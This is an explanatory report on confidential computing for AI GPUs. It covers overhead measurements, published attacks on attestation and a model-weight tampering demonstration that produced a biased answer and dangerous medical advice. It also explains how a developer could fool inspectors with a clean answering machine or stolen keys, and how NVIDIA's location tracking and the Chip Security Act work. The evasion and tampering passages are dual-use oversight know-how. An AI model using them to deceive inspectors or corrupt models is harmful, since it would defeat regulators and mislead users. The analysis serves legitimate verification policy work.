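The first Hopper studies are now mainly of historical interest. Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024) found an overhead below 5% for most typical queries. The fuller version, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), already located the bottleneck between the CPU and the GPU. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) measured launches up to 5.31 times slower and data movement up to 19.7 times slower.

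How much those overheads matter depends on the job. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 as it switched between three models, reloading the weights each time. The unprotected machine handled 45 to 70% more requests, so protection reduced throughput by 31 to 41%, mainly because models took longer to load.

The small slowdowns measured on Hopper don't carry over to newer chips. Yin and Wang found that protected copies ran at about the same speed on an H200 as on a B300, at 10 to 11 GB a second, compared with 55 without protection. A faster GPU finishes its computation sooner, so copying takes up a larger share of each step. With the same model and serving program, protection reduced speed by about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. Direct access through TDISP could remove most of this bottleneck,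 but none of these tests used it.

### The cost per token

Suppose a machine normally costs *P* an hour and produces *T* tokens an hour. With a surcharge *s* and a loss of speed *o*, it costs *P*(1 + *s*) and produces *T*(1 − *o*) tokens. Each token then costs

(1 + *s*) / (1 − *o*)

times as much as before. With a surcharge of 10% and a loss of 3%, that is 1.10 / 0.97 ≈ 1.134, or 13.4% more per token. The table combines the test results with the surcharges in the cloud providers' price lists. Google publishes no surcharge for B200s, so the B200 rows assume the 10% that it adds to the list price of an H100 machine.

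| Case | Surcharge | Speed lost | Cost per token, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200s, well configured | 10% (assumed) | 3% | 1.13 |
| One B200, software as shipped | 10% (assumed) | 34 to 39% | 1.68 to 1.80 |
| One H100 from Google, Flex-start (Wang and colleagues) | 10.7% | 15.0 to 17.5% | 1.30 to 1.34 |
| One H100 from Microsoft (Chrapek and colleagues) | none | 4.4 to 7.5% | 1.05 to 1.08 |

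The surcharge costs more than the lost speed when the software is well configured, but less with stock software. A customer who wants to save money should usually fix the software configuration before negotiating the surcharge.

The formula assumes that the machine is always busy. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, requests arrived more slowly than the B300 could answer them, and protection reduced throughput by only 1.1% because the machine had spare capacity. A company with GPUs that are often idle would pay the surcharge but might never notice the lower speed.

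For small jobs, a customer may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran the same 7-billion-parameter model on Intel CPUs inside a TEE, which reduced throughput by less than 10% when the model ran on one processor. For single requests, a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU, because most of the GPU's capacity went unused. The CPU's advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests, and also with longer prompts. Intel supported the study, so the result deserves some caution, but it is plausible for light use of small models. It is irrelevant to the large models that regulators worry about most.

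### Gaps in the evidence

All of these Blackwell results come from NVIDIA or from companies that sell confidential computing. These companies benefit from reporting small slowdowns, although Phala and Tinfoil also published unflattering results. A test of current chips by a university or government laboratory would be more useful than another vendor's benchmark. There also seem to be no public measurements of AMD's accelerators in a protected setup.

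The small percentages are less certain than they look. Confidential AI tested one server, and most of its results come from single runs. One configuration lost 4.8% in one run and 1.1% in another, and the company settled on about 3% only after repeating the test five times in each of two sessions. An early run showed a 16% loss on a job whose actual loss was 2%, because previous work had left the GPU in a bad state. Yin and Wang also relied on single runs, on borrowed B300s, and say their data can support only claims about large effects.

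The causes of the slowdown are hard to diagnose because confidential mode restricts other measuring tools as well as the performance counters. NVIDIA's profiler can't trace work on the GPU, and the GPU's event timers can return negative durations. Researchers have to infer the causes from total running times and CPU activity, which may be why the sellers disagree about them.

The 10 to 13% figure can't be applied to a frontier training run on thousands of chips, because none of the training tests went beyond eight GPUs in one server. Training across racks would add traffic between servers, which in confidential mode must pass through the CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which protected single-GPU machines exchanged data at 3 GB a second, compared with 40 GB a second without protection. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*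 (2025) had to imitate the encryption between GPUs in software, so its results are weak evidence about current hardware.

Confidential AI didn't measure start-up time, and other studies measured only parts of it. *EnclaveX* timed attestation of a CPU and GPU together at 1.16 seconds, with the verifier on the same server and Intel's certificates already stored there. Loading the model can take much longer. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto a protected B300 with vLLM's default loader, and 8.4 seconds with a loader they wrote for confidential mode. The difference would matter mainly to a service that starts machines on demand, because one that keeps a model running for weeks rarely has to load it.

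## What security research has found

A passing attestation is fairly strong evidence against tampering by attackers who have only remote access, including a cloud provider's own administrators. It is much weaker evidence against someone who can open the server, and it offers no protection from the company that made the chip. Since 2025, researchers have found weaknesses in most layers of these products. The most serious weaknesses require physical access or control over network traffic, and operators have both for their own machines.

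### Which attackers the products claim to stop

A product's threat model lists which attackers the maker claims to protect against and which it excludes. The table shows the threat models for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and the two CPU technologies they depend on. "Covered" means that the maker claims to protect the customer's data from that attacker, even if researchers have since broken the protection.

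| Attacker | NVIDIA confidential GPU | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hacker who takes over the host | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Malicious tenant on the same machine | Covered for direct access; unclear for side channels | Covered for direct access; unclear for side channels | Covered for direct access; unclear for side channels |
| Cloud administrator working remotely | Covered, except for shutting the machine down | Covered, except for shutting the machine down | Covered, except for shutting the machine down |
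| Operator with physical access | Covered for taps on the PCIe link; excluded for opening the chip package | Excluded for devices attached to the memory | Excluded for devices attached to the memory |
| Chip maker | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

NVIDIA's threat model builds on AMD's and Intel's because the GPU must be used with a confidential VM. Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who may already control the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor. NVIDIA adds attackers who read or alter the traffic between CPU and GPU, install different firmware on the GPU, move the GPU from one confidential VM to another, or remove it from the server.

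NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model, such as opening the chip's package to probe the wires or memory inside. Gu and colleagues consider these attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That risk would deter a thief with one GPU more than a developer with thousands, who could ruin a few while learning how to carry out the attack.

A malicious tenant might try to infer another tenant's secrets from hardware they share. According to Gu and colleagues, published attacks of this type on NVIDIA GPUs usually assume that attacker and victim both have direct access to the same GPU. In confidential mode, the two generally don't have such access. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, reports that customers could not split a confidential H100 into smaller units. CENSUS counts this as a limitation,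 but it also means that no other tenant shares the chip.

A tenant can also attack the host. Rowhammer attacks disturb memory until nearby bits change value. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that two research teams used such errors on two NVIDIA Ampere cards to gain full control of the host. Both attacks required that the IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, be off, as it is by default. NVIDIA had been recommending error-correcting memory as a defence for a year, according to Amir's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that in August 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto defeated error correction too, on an RTX A6000, with an attack called GPUThor.

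Ampere cards are older than NVIDIA's confidential mode, so none of these attacks broke attestation. A tenant who takes over a host gains roughly the powers of a cloud administrator, which a confidential VM should withstand. The attacks therefore give customers a reason to use confidential VMs, at least if they share a machine with strangers.

### What outsiders could check in NVIDIA's design

Gu and colleagues ran one H100 in a confidential VM on an AMD server and traced six routes that data and commands take between the VM and the GPU. For each route, they checked whether a hostile host could learn or change anything through the memory that the VM and GPU share.

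NVIDIA encrypts GPU commands and their results but leaves the labels and counters around them readable. A host could use these to follow some of the GPU's activity, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. Large transfers also took measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal how much data was moving. The signals confirming that the GPU had erased some memory were unprotected, so a host could tamper with them.

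The researchers did not recover a customer's data or forge an attestation. But they could not assess the most important route, which CUDA uses to send the customer's data, model weights and programs to the GPU, because NVIDIA has not released the source code for that part. Their results list the route's secrecy and integrity as unknown.

They also tested the firewall meant to keep the host away from the GPU's control registers, the small storage cells through which software manages a chip. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of about 4.2 million readings returned a value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 readings) in confidential mode. The firewall blocks nearly everything, but NVIDIA does not document what the registers that remain readable do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them open is safe.

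An attacker needs control of the host's software to exploit any of these weaknesses, and every operator has that control. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting the labels and disguising the timing. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have replied publicly. Newer versions of its driver use separate keys for erasing memory, but the confirmation signals remain unprotected. Direct access through TDISP could remove much of the problem.

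The GPU also inherits every weakness of the CPU beside it. Gu and colleagues cite eight works on security flaws in SEV-SNP and four on flaws in TDX. AMD and Intel can fix many such flaws with updates, and a relying party can reject machines that haven't installed them. But an update can't make old reports trustworthy. If researchers publish a flaw in June, a report that passed in March may have come from a machine that somebody had already exploited. This matters more to an inspector who uses stored reports to reconstruct a year of training than to a customer deciding whether to send data today.

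### A joint test of CPU and GPU on Google Cloud

In April 2025, CENSUS tested whether a customer could verify the CPU and GPU together on Google's confidential H100 machines, which were then in private preview. It used Intel's and NVIDIA's verification services.

The main attestation steps worked. CENSUS also built its own Linux image, calculated some of the expected CPU measurements in advance, and compared them with what the machine reported. One startup measurement matched exactly. CENSUS used a Google tool to reproduce the measurement of the VM's initial firmware as well, but part of that firmware's source code is closed. A customer could therefore confirm that the machine had started with Google's expected firmware, but could not check everything the firmware does.

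The study also shows how much the result depends on Intel. Each processor leaves the factory with two secret root keys, and Intel keeps a copy of one of them. Intel also controls the key that certifies a processor's attestation key, so CENSUS warns that the company could certify a replacement. CENSUS advises customers to check the measurements themselves instead of accepting a verdict from Intel's service. This would expose a careless or dishonest verdict but not a forged report, because someone who can certify a false key can use it to sign whatever measurements the customer expects. CENSUS does not suggest that Intel has ever done this.

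CENSUS reached these conclusions without attacking anything. The assumption that a customer could verify the whole chain independently failed. CENSUS shared the first version with Google and Intel for comment, and a revised version followed nine days later with only small corrections and a note. Some details may have changed since then.

### Cheap hardware attached to the memory

TEE.fail, an attack that researchers published in October 2025, is a more direct threat. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that it defeats the latest protections from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. The attacker needs physical access to the server and attaches a small, inexpensive device to its memory. The same article describes TEE.fail as the most recent of three new physical attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs), and criticises the "exaggerated promises" of companies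 that sell and use them.

The attack disproved the assumption that encryption would protect the contents of memory even from someone who could observe the hardware. It affects NVIDIA's product even though the device is attached to the server's main memory. The H100's own memory is hard to probe, but the CPU's memory usually comes in removable modules, so an attacker with access to the whole machine would naturally target those.

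AMD and Intel treat physical attacks of this kind as outside their threat models, so the customer has to rely on the building's locks and guards. NVIDIA's position is harder to interpret, because Gu and colleagues describe an exclusion for sophisticated attacks on the chip itself, while TEE.fail is simple and doesn't touch the GPU. A customer who read only about the GPU could easily expect protection that the CPU's maker never offered.

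For an inspector, the worst outcome of a physical attack would be the theft of an attestation key. With one CPU's key, an operator could sign a report that described approved software while the machine ran something else. The operator could keep doing this after removing the device used in the attack, so an inspector who opened the server later might find nothing wrong. The false reports would pass until the chip maker learned of the theft and revoked the key.

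### A sound report from the wrong machine

Attestation can also fail when nobody has tampered with the machine that answers. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research on attested TLS led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, a German university. Attested TLS adds attestation to the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections. The client assumes that the machine that passed the check is the one at the other end of the connection.

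The researchers found that an attacker can separate the attestation evidence from the connection, so that the client verifies a sound server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. They tested seven methods of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The attacker needs a compromised machine and a way to divert the client's traffic to it, which is much easier for an operator than for an outsider.

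The affected systems include Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product of the German company Edgeless Systems. The flaw is listed in the public database of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697 and rated high severity. An IETF group writing standards for attested connections has begun to include formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a protocol's design. There doesn't seem to be a complete fix yet. It is also unclear whether the flaw affects arrangements like the hospital's, where the broker encrypts its secret for a key named in the CPU's report and so depends less on the connection.

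An AI developer could use the same weakness against an inspector by keeping one clean machine to answer the inspector's requests while others did the prohibited work. Every field in the clean machine's report would be accurate. The inspector would notice only if they knew which chip belonged in which server and could confirm which server had replied.

### Changes after the check

The October 2026 demonstration by Eclypsium and NVIDIA, which Garland introduced, concerns what can happen after a machine passes attestation. It contradicts the assumption that a model stays the same once someone has verified its files. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the underlying report, which calls the difference between the verified files and the model in memory an "integrity gap".

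*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two examples the researchers gave. In one, they remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking urgent care. According to Eclypsium, such an attack takes less than a minute, and the model's users notice nothing.

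An attacker needs privileged access to the host or to a component such as its firmware, memory controller or management processor. In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) identifies the host as the easiest target. NVIDIA has described the management processor as a "potential compromise plane" where an intrusion may be impossible to detect. Eclypsium used NVIDIA's platform for the demonstration but says the problem isn't specific to NVIDIA.

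An NVIDIA spokesperson replied to Eclypsium's findings that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks them. This suggests that the protection was off on the demonstration machine. If so, the work shows what can go wrong on an ordinary AI server and supports the case for confidential mode. There is no public evidence that the attack works with confidential mode on, which would be much more serious. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in publicising the danger, but two independent hardware security experts endorsed its findings.

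Repeating the attestation would not reveal whether someone had changed the weights in memory, because the GPU's report would look the same before and after the change. The customer therefore has to rely on the TEE to prevent it.

### A trusted operator and a hostile one

Most business customers can accept these weaknesses. A large cloud provider has little to gain from attaching a probe to one customer's server, and would risk its contracts and reputation with its other customers. A dishonest employee or a hacker with an administrator's password is a more realistic danger, and attestation makes remote attacks by either much harder. A customer such as a bank no longer has to trust everyone who can log in to the host, only the few people who can reach the hardware, whom the provider already screens and watches.

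NVIDIA treats the host as untrusted, but in practice customers get the strongest protection when the machine's owner attacks only through software. An AI company that installs its weights in a customer's building is more exposed than the bank, because the customer's staff can open the machine at any time.

This problem is hardest for an inspector, because an AI developer that wanted to hide a prohibited training run could work on its own machines for months without supervision. The threat models exclude that kind of access. If breaking the rules gave the developer a lead over its competitors, the equipment for an attack like TEE.fail would cost almost nothing by comparison.

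A state would have even more resources, and might also pressure a chip maker. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training runs and to verify the limit with NVIDIA's attestation. China would have to trust an American company, and the United States would have to trust that Chinese laboratories hadn't extracted keys from the chips they held. Apple's requirement for evidence from two independent makers would reduce dependence on NVIDIA, but wouldn't help much if one government had influence over both.

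A national regulator with legal powers could reasonably give a passing attestation more weight than a treaty partner could, even if the two reports were identical, because the regulator is checking companies rather than a state. A company that tampered with its servers would need several employees to keep the secret, and any of them could report it. If the penalty were a large fine or prosecution, many companies wouldn't take the risk.

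### Seals, cameras and site visits

Physical inspection could provide some of the protection the chips lack. The International Atomic Energy Agency already combines seals, cameras and visits to keep track of nuclear material. In a data centre, a seal would show whether anyone had opened a server since the last visit, and cameras could record who had. These measures would work well against attacks like TEE.fail, which require physical access to the memory. An inspector standing beside a server could also check that the attestation report came from that server and not from an untampered machine elsewhere.

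Inspectors wouldn't have to open every server. CENSUS describes certification keys that are specific to each processor, so if every machine had to answer with its own key, a developer would have to tamper with every machine whose work it wanted to hide. Suppose it had 10,000 servers and used 1,250 of them, with eight GPUs each, for a secret run on 10,000 GPUs. An inspector who examined 25 servers at random would have a chance of about

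1 − (1 − 1,250/10,000)^25 ≈ 96%

of picking at least one that the developer had altered. A small violation would be harder to catch. With only ten altered servers, the same 25 checks would find one about 2.5% of the time.

The calculation assumes that tampering leaves visible traces, but a developer who had stolen the keys and removed the equipment might leave none. Seals would therefore have to be in place from the start, ideally before the servers reached the developer. The inspector would also need a complete list of machines to sample from.

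Maintenance would be a constant difficulty because parts fail regularly in a large cluster and technicians have to open servers to replace them. If each repair required an inspector, the developer would lose computing time. If technicians could break and replace the seals themselves, a broken seal would no longer be strong evidence of tampering. A compromise might be to let technicians remove a whole server on camera and reseal it only after an inspector had examined it, but this would require spare machines and a permanent inspection staff.

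Developers would also worry about what inspectors and cameras might see, especially if the inspectors came from a rival country. Even perfect seals would address only the problems that involve opening a server. They wouldn't reveal an unpatched flaw in the confidential VM or what NVIDIA's closed firmware does, and a report would still pass if the chip maker had misused the key that signed it.

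## NVIDIA's fleet monitoring and location software

Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's free monitoring service, attests customers' newer GPUs every day and displays a location for each machine. NVIDIA developed it while members of Congress were pressing chipmakers to track their exports, so it is the clearest case so far of a commercial attestation feature overlapping with something a government wants to verify. But the attestation covers only the chip's identity and firmware, and NVIDIA has published nothing about the released service that shows it verifies the location.

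### From smuggling cases to a free product

In May 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts the two statements and argues that NVIDIA's business had never required it to know where its chips ended up.

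By December 2025, US prosecutors had accused China-linked groups of trying to smuggle more than $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips. In March 2026, they charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Press reports also claimed that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained models on smuggled Blackwell chips. NVIDIA replied that it had seen no verified evidence of this, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

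In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech* (2025) reported that NVIDIA had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. NVIDIA had demonstrated it privately but not released it. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a fuller version of the same story, says that customers would install the software themselves and that it would estimate a chip's location from the time messages took to travel to and from NVIDIA's servers. An NVIDIA official expected it to be about as accurate as other internet-based location services.

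The next day NVIDIA published its own description of the software, without mentioning smuggling or location verification. It described an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that helps data centres find overheating, wasted power and failing parts, and said that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The company also told Reuters that the data it received were "read only" and that "There is no kill switch". NVIDIA's description is compatible with the earlier one, because one program can collect fault data for an operator and location data for a regulator.

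*NVIDIA Launches Fleet Intelligence for GPU Monitoring* (Pinkston, 2026) dates Fleet Intelligence's general release to 11 May 2026. The service is free, unlike a commercial attestation licence, and NVIDIA offers it to owners, operators and cloud tenants. An agent, a small program on each server, sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud. It also has NVIDIA's remote verifier check the GPU once a day or whenever the customer asks.

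The daily check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The service can monitor Hopper chips but not attest them, although Hopper supports attestation in other NVIDIA products. The check therefore excludes many of the chips that worried the US government. According to TechInformed, the smuggling cases of 2025 involved H100s and H200s, which are both Hopper chips. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell the H200 to approved customers in China.

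### Where the displayed location comes from

The released service records a public internet address and a location, with a city, a country and coordinates, for each machine, according to NVIDIA's *Get detailed node information*. The documentation doesn't describe how the service obtains the location. It may look it up from the internet address, which an owner could disguise by routing the connection through another country. The attestation results for the same machine include the usual items, such as the nonce, the certificates and the firmware, but have no field for location or signal delay.

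The sample record doesn't help, because NVIDIA filled it with invented values. It lists the machine's location as Baltimore and its integrity as "Verified", although the details underneath show a failed attestation.

Customers can also group machines into "compute zones", which NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes as sets of machines in similar locations, such as a data centre, a state or a country. In the version the guide covers, customers create the zones and assign machines to them by hand, so an owner could put a server in Shenzhen into a zone called "Malaysia".

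Customers still appear to choose their own zone labels, although a later change makes the labels look more objective. According to the release notes, NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, the agent has managed zones "automatically" since version 1.4.1, and customers can no longer create them through the website. But the agent appears to take the zone from a setting that the customer enters when installing it, since NVIDIA's *Releases* lists that setting among the new features of agent version 1.3.0.

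None of the release notes up to version 1.9 lists location verification as a feature. Version 1.9 renamed several fields, including "geoLocation" to "location" and "integrityCheck" to "verificationCheck". The "verificationCheck" field still refers to the GPU's firmware, though someone reading a record quickly might take it as a check on the location.

NVIDIA may still be working on the delay-based method, or may have built it into something it hasn't documented. Based on public evidence, the released service lets customers group machines by site and see an unverified location.

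The service can also produce an inventory report digitally signed by NVIDIA. For each machine, NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* lists the location, the internet address, the GPUs' serial numbers and the result of the integrity check. A regulator could compare those serial numbers with export records. The signature shows that the report came from NVIDIA's service and that nobody has edited it since. It doesn't make the location more reliable, though a reader could easily assume that it does.

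An owner can restrict the report to certain zones, groups or tags before downloading it, so a regulator would have to ask for a report with no filters. Machines that the owner has removed from the service stay in the report with their removal date, which would make it harder to enrol a server for an inspection and then quietly remove it.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

The delay-based method depends on a physical limit. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond (ms). A server that sends a question and waits for the answer measures a round trip, so the signal covers the distance twice. If the answer arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most

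*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t* km

away. A round trip of 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server.

The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance the formula gives, because cables rarely run in a straight line, routers take time to pass messages on, and the chip needs time to answer. The owner can make the chip look even farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it look closer than it is, because the signal can't arrive sooner than physics permits.

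Suppose a company has permission to run GPUs in Malaysia, and a trusted server in Singapore checks their location. A valid answer within 10 ms rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore. If the company had moved the GPUs to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, an answer would take at least 26 ms. But a 30 ms answer doesn't show that the GPUs are in China, because a busy network in Malaysia could cause the same delay. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but can't locate a missing one. Answers to several servers narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

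Sites near a border are much harder to check. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there could confirm that a chip was still in Vietnam only if the chip's reply arrived within about 1.4 ms. Delays from ordinary network equipment could take up much of that time.

The 200 km figure also assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals in air cover almost 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a chain of microwave relays could keep a chip farther away than the formula implies. A strict limit would allow 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip, or 1,500 km for 10 ms. With that limit, a measurement from the Singapore server could still rule out mainland China.

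The method works only if the response comes from the GPU itself. Otherwise a smuggler could ship the GPUs to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to respond in their place. The server therefore sends a nonce, which the GPU signs with a key that never leaves the chip. The computer in Malaysia would have to forward the nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the extra delay would reveal that the GPU is elsewhere. The nonce has to be unpredictable, or the smuggler could have the GPU sign responses in advance and store them on the computer in Malaysia. If someone extracted the GPU's key, that computer could sign the nonces itself, so the location check can be no more secure than the hardware root of trust.

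The time the chip takes to sign also adds to the measured delay. A full attestation is far too slow. *EnclaveX* reports 1.16 seconds, which would only place the chip within 116,000 km, almost three times the Earth's circumference. A practical system would need the GPU to first prove its identity through an ordinary attestation, then answer a short timed question using a fast calculation with a key inside the chip. The server could also subtract the usual calculation time from the delay, but an owner who sped up the calculation could then move the chip 100 km farther away undetected for every millisecond saved.

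NVIDIA hasn't explained whether the GPU itself signs the answer to the timing test. Outlook Business reports that the software combines attestation data with signal delays, and Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* says it compares response times with expected values. If the agent on the server answered the timing test while the GPU attested separately, a smuggler could run the agent in Malaysia and pass on evidence from a GPU in China. Also, comparing delays with expected values can estimate where an honest machine is, but it sets no firm limit on where a dishonest one could be.

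### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make voluntary tracking mandatory. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. The original text required covered chips to be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" within 180 days, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

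Later versions give the government more choice. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allows regular on-site audits, certifications by a US company that keeps secure control of the chips, timed checks against a "trusted, landmark server", or other methods the Secretary of Commerce approves. The certifications are statements by a company about its own chips, so they don't require hardware attestation. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 extends the deadline to a year. It calls for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.

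In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) mainly objects that the March text accepts any one of these methods and requires inspections only to be "periodic". An owner who knew the date could move chips back before the inspectors arrived. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but this reading fits the passages quoted. Under this reading, the Commerce Department could still rely on audits if the Act became law, leaving the chips' ability to attest unused.

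The industry disagreed about whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but other companies signed a letter supporting the bill in June. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do what the bill requires, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. This is weak evidence because Foster says NVIDIA never put it in writing, the company didn't respond to questions, and the summary contains a claim about NVIDIA's leadership that doesn't fit Huang's Senate testimony three weeks later. Still, NVIDIA had already confirmed to Reuters that it had built a version of the technology, so "infeasible"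 looks too strong, at least for a rough check by country.

By July 2026 the bill's supporters planned to get it through Congress by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reports plans to include it in the Senate's version with two other bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict exports of chips and of the machines that make them. The negotiated defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that it includes all three and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. On 9 December the defence bill still needed to go through the House Rules Committee and then final votes in both chambers, according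 to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and those GPUs will pass every location test run from Singapore. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To enforce that rule, officials need to know who a data centre's customers are, and neither Fleet Intelligence nor signal-delay measurements can identify them.

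The Senate also passed a bill in May 2026 to reward people who report illegal chip exports. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Senator Warner's office, 2026) describes a whistleblower programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. An informant could reveal a false customer name or a hidden warehouse, which signals from a chip would not expose.

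### Kill switches, backdoors and location checks

NVIDIA set out its objections to built-in controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A kill switch would let someone disable a GPU remotely, and a backdoor would give someone hidden access to it. NVIDIA argues that either would be a permanent flaw that hackers could find and use, in chips that also run hospital scanners and air-traffic systems. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt messages while still letting officials read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the design, and NVIDIA says the backdoor undermined users' confidence.

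This argument is strong against kill switches but weaker against location checks. Clipper gave the government a way to read users' messages, whereas a location check needs only a signed answer to a random number, which the GPU already produces whenever it attests. NVIDIA itself accepts optional software that the user controls, such as Fleet Intelligence, but objects to features built into the chip. Its main disagreement with the bill's supporters is over whether a GPU's owner should be able to refuse location checks.

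The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that the bill's compulsory location features could compromise the systems the chips power. The risk depends on the design. A timed query that used the GPU's existing attestation functions would add little for an attacker to exploit, while new firmware that accepted messages from the internet would add much more. Software experts told Reuters that NVIDIA could build location verification without weakening its products' security.

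China's regulators were worried about both tracking and remote shutdown. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. It has since published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent, so outsiders can see what data the agent sends. But much of the GPU's firmware, where a kill switch would most likely be, remains closed. The regulator therefore cannot fully confirm NVIDIA's denial, and the company has a commercial reason to avoid the word "tracking" in its product descriptions.

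NVIDIA's one power that comes close to remote control is revoking a GPU's certificate. The GPU then fails attestation, and a customer whose key broker requires a pass can't start a confidential job on it. The chip still works and can run ordinary jobs, but for a company whose business depends on attested machines, losing the certificate could be almost as disruptive as losing the chip.

Supporters of mandatory checks say the checks require neither surveillance nor a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that timed checks protect privacy and would let the United States export more chips. Without them, it says, officials must either restrict sales broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve sales and accept smuggling. The argument is plausible for countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, where the bill's supporters expect tracking to make sales safer.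 But the checks would do little to reassure Chinese buyers, whose government objects to the tracking itself.

Some supporters want stronger controls. Foster plans a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Presumably this would block chips without a valid licence, which is much closer to the control that NVIDIA opposes. NVIDIA's fear that location checks would lead to stronger controls therefore has some basis, although Foster's proposal would need a separate vote.

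### Owners who decline

Because Fleet Intelligence is optional, a smuggler can choose not to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* made this point when NVIDIA announced the service. An owner's refusal is hard for a regulator to interpret, because many honest owners also have good reasons to decline. They may already have monitoring tools, keep their machines off the internet, or not want NVIDIA to see how heavily they use their GPUs.

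Suppose that 2% of owners have diverted chips and that none of them installs the software. If 40% of honest owners install it, the chance that an owner who declines is a smuggler is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.60) ≈ 3.3%,

barely higher than before. If 95% of honest owners install it, the figure rises to about 29%, enough to justify an inspection. Declining is therefore informative only if almost every honest owner takes part, and NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published any figures on how many do. A smuggler could also enrol the machines that are still in the right place and leave out the rest.

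If the law required GPUs to report their location, a missing report would be more suspicious, because honest owners could no longer decline to send one. The strictest option in the Chip Security Act would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online. A smuggler could still keep the GPU off the internet, and officials couldn't tell a smuggled chip from one that had broken down or was sitting in a warehouse. But they would have the serial numbers of the GPUs that had stopped reporting and the names of the companies that bought them.

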